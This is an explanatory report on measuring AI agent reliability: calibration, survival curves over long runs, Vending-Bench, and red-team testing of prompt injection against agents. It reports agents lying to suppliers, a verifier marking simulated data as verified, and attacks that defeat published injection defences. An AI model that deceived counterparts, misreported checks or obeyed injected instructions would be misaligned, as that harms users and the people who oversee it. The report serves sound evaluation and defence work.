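$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \text{average of } (c - y)^2.$$

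Here c is the stated confidence after a task, from 0 to 1, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the average is over all tasks. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after each of two tasks but got only one right. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41, so the score is 1 − 0.41, or 0.59. If it had reported 30% for the task it got wrong, the score would have been 0.95.

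An agent that reports a 50% chance of success after every task scores 0.75 whether or not it succeeds, so the reports of an agent that scores lower are worse than no information. Nine of the 15 agents on the tracker score below 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeds 80% of the time, scores 0.81. It would have scored about 0.84 by reporting 80% every time.

The Brier score combines two abilities, which the team also measures separately. Calibration is whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate on average, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. To measure discrimination, the team pairs every success with every failure and counts how often the success has the higher confidence. Princeton University's *Methodology* counts ties as half, so an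 agent that guesses scores about 0.5.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Rabanser and colleagues think changes in training may have made models less overconfident, but higher accuracy could produce much of the same improvement. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 10. Higher accuracy can't be the full explanation, though, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

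Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it has stayed about the same, and in some recent models it has worsened. Scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent is tied for the lowest. On τ-bench, most models would have gained nothing from setting aside the tasks they were least confident about. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own failures.

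For a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person, discrimination is more useful than calibration. If an agent handles 1,000 requests, succeeds on 800 and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't tell which 200 to check. The confidence reports are also less useful because the team asked for them after the agent had finished, when a wrong refund could already have gone through. A person could correct the refund, but a warning after an irreversible action would come too late.

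### How much has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose steadily. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, overall reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%.

Reliability improves less than task success, but the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest. The two scales aren't directly comparable because even the weakest agent has a high reliability score, which leaves little room for improvement. That score is high partly because almost every agent handles tool faults and changed formats well. It is fairer to compare how far each measure falls short of perfect. Between the lowest and highest scores, the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a little less than 60%, while the failure rate drops from 83% to 20%, about three-quarters.

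The trend also depends on the benchmark. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong. But two benchmarks are too few to separate this effect from other differences between them, such as difficulty, and the researchers list the small number of benchmarks among the study's limits. The result doesn't establish how reliability is changing in other fields, such as software engineering or accounting.

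When the team audited their harness for GAIA, they found three ways for agents to access the correct answers, including copies of the benchmark online, and closed them for the final version. They also found that a missing piece of software had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Failing a task on every run counts as perfect consistency, so a fault in the harness can make an agent look steadier than it is.

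As of 25 November 2026, the newest models in Princeton University's tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It has no results for GPT-6 Astra or its successor. The finding of small gains therefore covers only models released up to May 2026 and could already be out of date.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a benchmark of 544 easy questions, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. In one question, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

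*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam whose questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout. These variations go further than the Princeton rewordings, which were supposed to leave the task unchanged. A model that has learned the answer to one question may still fail when, for example, the picture has more mugs.

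The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model gets all four questions right on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on family pass^4, averaging 85.8%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. All five scored 100% on the corresponding pass@4 measure, which credits a success on any of the four attempts, so the failures came from inconsistency more than from a complete inability to do the tasks.

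The failures must cluster in a minority of families. If errors were independent, a model that answered each question correctly 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families, and the actual average is much higher. METR's data showed a similar pattern, with most of a model's runs on a given task ending the same way.

These scores overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models get wrong. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person.

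The selection also puts the five models used to choose the questions at a disadvantage against newer models, because the set includes questions that each of the five is known to have failed. A newer model's lead may therefore overstate how much reliability has improved. The scores are more useful for tracking future models on the same questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind has withheld 432 of the 544 questions to keep those models from learning the answers.

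Humanity's First Exam tests single answers, not agents. Kelly and colleagues left out tools and harnesses so that the results would reflect the model alone. An agent might do better than its model if it can enlarge a picture or check its count with a program. It might do worse because it can act on a wrong answer and build later steps on it.

How much the results matter for an agent depends on how much it relies on vision. Visual mistakes, such as misjudging positions or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. An agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots needs this kind of vision for almost every click, while one that handles refunds through a text-based database may rarely need it.

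## How long can an agent run before it fails?

The Princeton team repeated tasks with a definite end, but companies also want agents that keep working for days or weeks. An agent that handles one refund well might still lose track of orders or its instructions after a thousand refunds. To study this, researchers have used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that measures how long patients live and machine parts last.

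### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not failed by each point in time. The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails in the next unit of time, given that it has not failed so far. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs, and 200 fail in the first hour, 160 in the second and 128 in the third. Failures drop only because fewer runs are left. The hazard is 20% in each hour, since 160 is 20% of the remaining 800 and 128 is 20% of the remaining 640.

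To get from hazards to survival, the tester multiplies the chances of getting through each hour. Here 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 gives 51% after three hours. If runs fail at a constant rate λ at every moment, the survival curve is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Some runs stop without failing, for example because the test period ends. Statisticians call these runs censored, and leaving them out would make the agent look worse than it is. Testers usually account for them with a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs that last beyond each point in time. Each time a run fails, the tester multiplies the current estimate by the share of ongoing runs that did not fail. If one of ten ongoing runs fails, the estimate drops by a tenth. A censored run counts as ongoing until it stops.

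### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord used data from METR, which measures a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it.

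Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. If this explanation is right, agents are also bad at recovering from their mistakes.

The constant-hazard model has only one number to fit, and it matched METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, though Ord didn't compare them formally. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought the difference from the prediction was within the noise.

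Under the model, the 99% horizon is only about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have a 99% horizon of 7 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 42 seconds. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the 131-day doubling time that METR has since measured, the delay would be a little over two years.

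People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%.

### Why Ord changed his mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

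$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises, as it does for a part that wears out. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. Zhao gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people.

Ord found the consistency of this result persuasive and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. Adding an adjustable parameter to a curve always improves its fit, but would not by itself make κ clearly less than 1 for every model.

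For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the choice of κ makes a large difference on tasks that are much shorter or longer:

| κ | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 2 hours | Success at 4 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ord's original model) | 84% | 25% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 74% | 35% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 41% | 31% | 0.04 seconds |

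The last figure can't be right, since people can do many things that take longer than 0.04 seconds with 99% reliability. A curve that fits well in the middle of the data can be badly wrong at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, although METR's curve fits the data slightly better. He leans towards the Weibull curve on general grounds but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

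If the hazard does fall during a task, a run that had gone well for six hours would be less likely to fail in its seventh hour than it was in its first, so supervisors could concentrate on checking the start.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Zhao objects that the same curve can appear even if no run ever becomes safer. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks. On half of them it fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, so about 10% of those runs fail within an hour. On the other half it fails at a constant rate of 2 per hour, so about 86% fail within an hour.

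| Time | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 1.05 |
| 1 hour | 452 | 68 | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 409 | 9 | 0.14 |

The average failure rate among runs still going falls by almost nine-tenths because most of the hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. The nine hard tasks that remain after two hours are as likely to fail in the next hour as they were in the first. A company could justify relaxing its supervision at that point for most runs, but not for these hard tasks, which are the most likely to fail.

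Ord had anticipated this problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that whenever the slope β of METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture in which the hazard on every task rises. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, all with constant hazards, and fitted a Weibull curve, κ came out at 0.53, which is lower than the value of about 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

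### What repeated runs can show

Running each task twice helps separate the two explanations. In the example above, the agent succeeds on 52% of one-hour tasks in a single run. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%, of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, both runs succeed 42% of the time, because a task the agent completes once is probably an easy one.

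Zhao uses this to test whether the hazard changes within a task. If it is constant, two separate one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. In the example both are 42%. If the hazard falls during a task, two first hours are riskier than a first hour followed by a second, and the chance of two successes will be lower than the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises, it will be higher. In Zhao's model the general relationship is

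$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right),$$

where k is the shape of the hazard within a task, with the same meaning as κ but without the effect of mixing.

When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the strongest models, the estimates indicated a rising hazard for all five in METR's older set of 170 tasks and for nine out of ten in the 228-task set. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao cites, independently reached a similar conclusion.

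The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, though. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer set that METR had timed with people, the finding held for none of the ten models. An outage that hit runs launched together would also make a constant hazard look like a rising one. Using only pairs of runs from different batches reduces this problem. In the newer data, Zhao could do this for only five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five still showed a rise.

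The comparison also depends on the first hour of a two-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data can't establish this because each task has only one length and METR's curve uses only the final result.

### Four experiments on the prefix assumption

Zhao therefore built a task that could be made longer without changing its beginning. The model gets a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number from one list and adds the next from the other. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, so the model should do equally well on the first 24 steps of both.

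It did not. Zhao ran four experiments with methods fixed in advance, each with 100 new problems and eight runs of every problem at each length. In the first, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The later experiments found the same effect:

| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Loss of accuracy on them when the task was twice as long |
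|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, at two randomness settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 31.5 points |

To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. Most of the loss remained, even though the longer lists added just 144 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) to the prompt. Asking for more steps made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

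Zhao also compared the two halves of the longer runs, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. On at least some problems, the risk of an error built up faster in the second half than in the first. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting a long job into parts could help if real work behaves like this and someone can verify the result handed from one part to the next.

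These results come from two open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect is only weak evidence about an agent managing a database. But a longer real task may well begin with a longer brief or more files, and METR's data can't be used to tell whether that makes the first steps harder. To learn how risk develops during a run, a tester has to record at several points whether the run is still correct.

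### Twenty chances to give up

A survival test keeps an agent working until it fails or the test period ends, and records when it failed, if it did. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs of a very simple survival test based on the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or eat its marshmallow. Eating ended the run with one marshmallow, and waiting until the end earned two. The researchers counted the decision to eat as the failure.

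Researchers tested eight models in 64 conditions. The conditions differed in which character the model played, how much that character liked marshmallows, whether the model could see what others were doing, and whether it had to question itself before acting. About one run in six ended early, and runs lasted an average of 16.5 of the 20 steps.

The models' failures followed different patterns over time. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, almost constant risk of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to fail at the start. For Llama 3.1-8B and Devstral Small, the risk peaked once early and again late. The difference between the last two groups matters to a company deciding when to check on an agent, but a single success rate would not show it.

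Zhao's objection applies here too, because each model's curve combines all 64 conditions. Telling a model to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.7. The child runs would tend to drop out early and leave the safer ones, so the hazard after the first few steps could fall even if no individual run became safer. But mixing can't explain the late peaks for Llama and Devstral. If each run's hazard were constant, the combined hazard could not rise, so some of those runs must have become riskier over time.

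Eating the marshmallow may not count as a failure. The rules allowed the model to eat at any time, and a model that eats while playing a child who craves sweets may be following its instructions well. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that differences between characters may reflect goals set by the prompt. All eight models are also well behind today's best. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about how long current agents last. A company running its own test could define failure as the first unauthorised payment or broken instruction.

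### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, has a much longer test called Vending-Bench. According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the original 2025 version had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email and moves the goods from storage to the machine. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends in bankruptcy if the agent can't pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The second version added suppliers who try to cheat the agent or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

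In late September 2026, the five models with the highest average balance at the end of the year were:

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |

The averages come from only five or six runs per model. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6 Sol by about $1,090, but Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,074 for Astra's score alone. The two models differ more clearly in cost. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

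For the leading models, Vending-Bench 2 now seems to test business skill more than reliability over long periods, although Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, presents it as a reliability test. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, found that the best performers used their tools at a steady rate all year, showed no sign of getting worse, and were good at getting low prices. It estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so a model can run the business all year without trouble and still score poorly. The ranking also doesn't show how many runs went bankrupt or on what day, which a survival curve would need.

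A newer model doesn't necessarily do better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have caused the small orders, but the report doesn't establish that.

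The final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was already getting prices that its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched those prices. The agent was doing well if failure meant bankruptcy, but if the tester had defined failure as the first lie to a supplier, the run would have lasted less than a week.

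Andon Labs has since started a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. The early examples on its website had few sales and were all losing money. One, a shop for same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503.

### Where long runs go wrong

A survival curve shows when runs fail but not when the trouble started. Wang and colleagues looked for that starting point in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required research. Claude read each run and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. The researchers haven't yet had people repeat this work to see if they agree with Claude.

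Other researchers had already asked people to mark the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check of Claude's choices. Claude's choice was within one step of the human choice in 59% of these runs. When the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that an agent later acted on.

In these 88 runs, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. If each run had one fault, equally likely to occur at any point, the typical figure would be 50%. Early steps such as planning therefore seem to be especially risky. But part of the difference comes from the method, because Claude recorded the earliest fault, and about a third of the 95 runs contained a second, unrelated fault that also contributed to the failure. Many runs were also short. Half of those in the larger group had nine steps or fewer, and 18%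 of the way through a nine-step run is roughly the second step. However, Wang and colleagues cite a separate study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, which also found that the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

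These percentages describe only failed runs. An agent that notices contrary evidence and corrects itself is more likely to succeed, which would keep its run out of the sample, so the study can't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed runs, but they haven't rerun any of them with a reviewer.

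An agent, a tool or a checker flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they repeated the same loop in a different form. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough to fix the problem in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would probably have made the same mistake again.

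## How is an agent tested against an adaptive attacker?

The Princeton team broke an agent's tools at random to measure how often it fails when faults arrive by chance, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes a customer-service agent send out another customer's records. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, and could reasonably report that the agent copes well with rewording. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. Security therefore depends on the worst input an attacker can find and how much effort it takes to find it.

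Random testing can reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. A dishonest customer who is refused by such an agent could get the refund by asking again, without a clever attack.

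### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tools' output all reach the model in a single text, so the model has to work out which parts to treat as instructions. Prompt injection exploits its mistakes. In a direct injection, the user writes the hostile text to try to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, an outsider puts it in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The user may be innocent and have only asked for a summary of their inbox.

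*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, which has since been fixed. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An injection may only make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent with tools run code, send data to a stranger or take an irreversible action.

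### What a red-team test has to specify

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker, which security engineers call a threat model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give a fairly complete one for a public competition held by the security company Gray Swan AI:

| What to specify | Choice in the competition |
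|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent carry out one named harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read |
| Access | The attacker writes a fixed part of one email, file, web page or similar source |
| Knowledge | The attacker sees the conversation so far, the exact action wanted and which tools the agent has used, but not the tools' full definitions |
| Budget | Three weeks of human effort for a share of $40,000 |
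| Tries | Repeated attempts with feedback, but the agent responds only once in each attempt |
| Success | The agent carries out the action, and its final reply to the user gives no sign of it |

The test includes the condition about the final reply because users rarely read the log of what an agent did. This condition lowers the measured rates a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those passed the check on the reply, so its headline rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a headline rate of 0.5%, but only about a quarter of its harmful actions passed the check, so it must have carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is the relevant one if the attacker wants to destroy a database and doesn't mind being noticed.

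Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only what the model writes, those who also see the probabilities it assigns to each word, and those who can inspect its internal workings. The paper assumes that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and counts a defence as insecure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day. That standard is reasonable for an agent that can move money, though demanding for one that only books meeting rooms.

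### Attack success over many attempts

Testers usually report the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

This is pass@k from the attacker's side. Small rates add up quickly:

| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
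|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who reads the agent's reply and adjusts the next attempt can do better than the formula predicts. The formula can also overestimate the attacker's success, because on some tasks every attack may fail.

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, fit the second pattern. When the agent used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and reached nearly 100% long before the 200th. A likely explanation is that the attacks worked quickly in some scenarios and never in others.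 If so, a company needs to know which scenarios are vulnerable.

Extra safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed all 200 times even without those safeguards. A single rate for "the model" would hide this difference between ways of using it.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive programs and people

Early tests of agents used fixed lists of attacks. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, planted known hostile instructions in the data that agents read while doing simulated tasks. A fixed list takes little effort to run, gives every agent the same test and shows whether an old weakness has come back. But it can't adjust to a new defence, and a developer can train a model to resist the listed attacks without making it safe from others.

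Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much this matters by attacking 12 published defences. In their automated attacks, a program writes candidate attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the scores to write better ones. One version repeatedly varies the most promising candidates. Another trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning during the attack.

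Three of the defences had done well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of the three.

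Results for another defence, MELON, show why a test must state what the attacker knows. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never worked, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario. The humans were credited with a scenario if any one of them beat it. This suits a worst-case test, where the best attacker is the one who matters, but it gives little information about what a typical attacker could do.

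The success rates don't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought would work best against each. No such experiment can prove a defence secure. A tester can report at most that capable people and programs tried hard to break it and failed, so a low attack success rate is more convincing when more effort went into the attacks.

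### Two public competitions

The largest competition of this kind ran for a month in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes worth $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition. AI systems judged each entry first, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals.

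More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every type of scenario tested. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with an agent, and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This is especially bad for autonomous agents, because their job is to read outside material and take actions.

The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in close to 100% of scenarios. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the figures show what someone with a good collection of attacks can do, and a person starting from nothing would need longer.

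In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published results from their competition, which tested 13 newer models against indirect injection only. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This competition also required the attack to stay hidden and counted success differently, so the lower rates don't show that agents had become safer since 2025.

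Another way to compare models is to count the scenarios that at least one participant broke. In the final results, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13, or about a third. For a company using Opus, this count is more informative than the 0.5% average.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks with a single response, because the participants knew more than most real attackers would. But the average also includes failed experiments and attempts by beginners. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and an expert's success rate could be well above the average. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to attack.

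Attacks that beat the strongest model were especially likely to work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on one company's model and use them against another's, and a tester can save effort by starting with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models.

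Gray Swan sells security testing for AI, and several of the researchers work for companies whose models were tested. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it harder to favour one company. Researchers from the UK and US institutes also co-wrote the paper, and both institutes received the full data.

### Figures in the 2026 system cards

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's automated tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks therefore succeeded about one-eighteenth as often against Astra (0.21% versus 3.77%). Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly every case.

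If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of getting through, which is a small number for a program that can send emails all day. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. A real attacker may be less skilled than the testing program, or may have to get past other safeguards first.

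The testing program, GPT-Red, is an AI model that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks, and OpenAI also uses it to train its models to resist them. Nasr and colleagues found that training against a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection from new ones, but they think training against an attacker that keeps adapting can work, at least for the kinds of attack it uses. Astra's improvement may well be real for attacks like GPT-Red's, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can resist a person who tries a different kind of attack.

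OpenAI uses a stricter measure for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help from the model. The model passes only if it stays safe in all n attempts by an attacker that adapts to its answers over several turns. This is the security counterpart of pass^k, and it would suit injections too. OpenAI tested the model against different attackers from the ones it had trained on, so the improvement it found is better evidence that the training generalises.

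Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An agent can be good at ignoring instructions hidden in a web page and still accept a user's false claim to have the manager's permission, so a company needs to test for both weaknesses.

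### Task success and wrongful refusals

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also need to report how often the agent completes the user's task while under attack, and how often it refuses honest requests when nobody is attacking. The first figure matters because an attacker who can't take control of an agent may still stop it working. Refusing honest requests can be the bigger problem in everyday use. If an agent receives 10,000 messages a day and ten are hostile, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages will stop about 100 of them, ten times the number of attacks.

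Security and usefulness can conflict. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for injections. Many of the attacks that got through looked like ordinary office notes, and the detectors could not have caught them without raising many more false alarms. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, which is some evidence that it did not become safer just by refusing more. But that result comes mainly from conversations on sensitive topics, so a company would still have to measure how often its own agent rejects a genuine invoice.

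### Evaluator models that keep up the pressure

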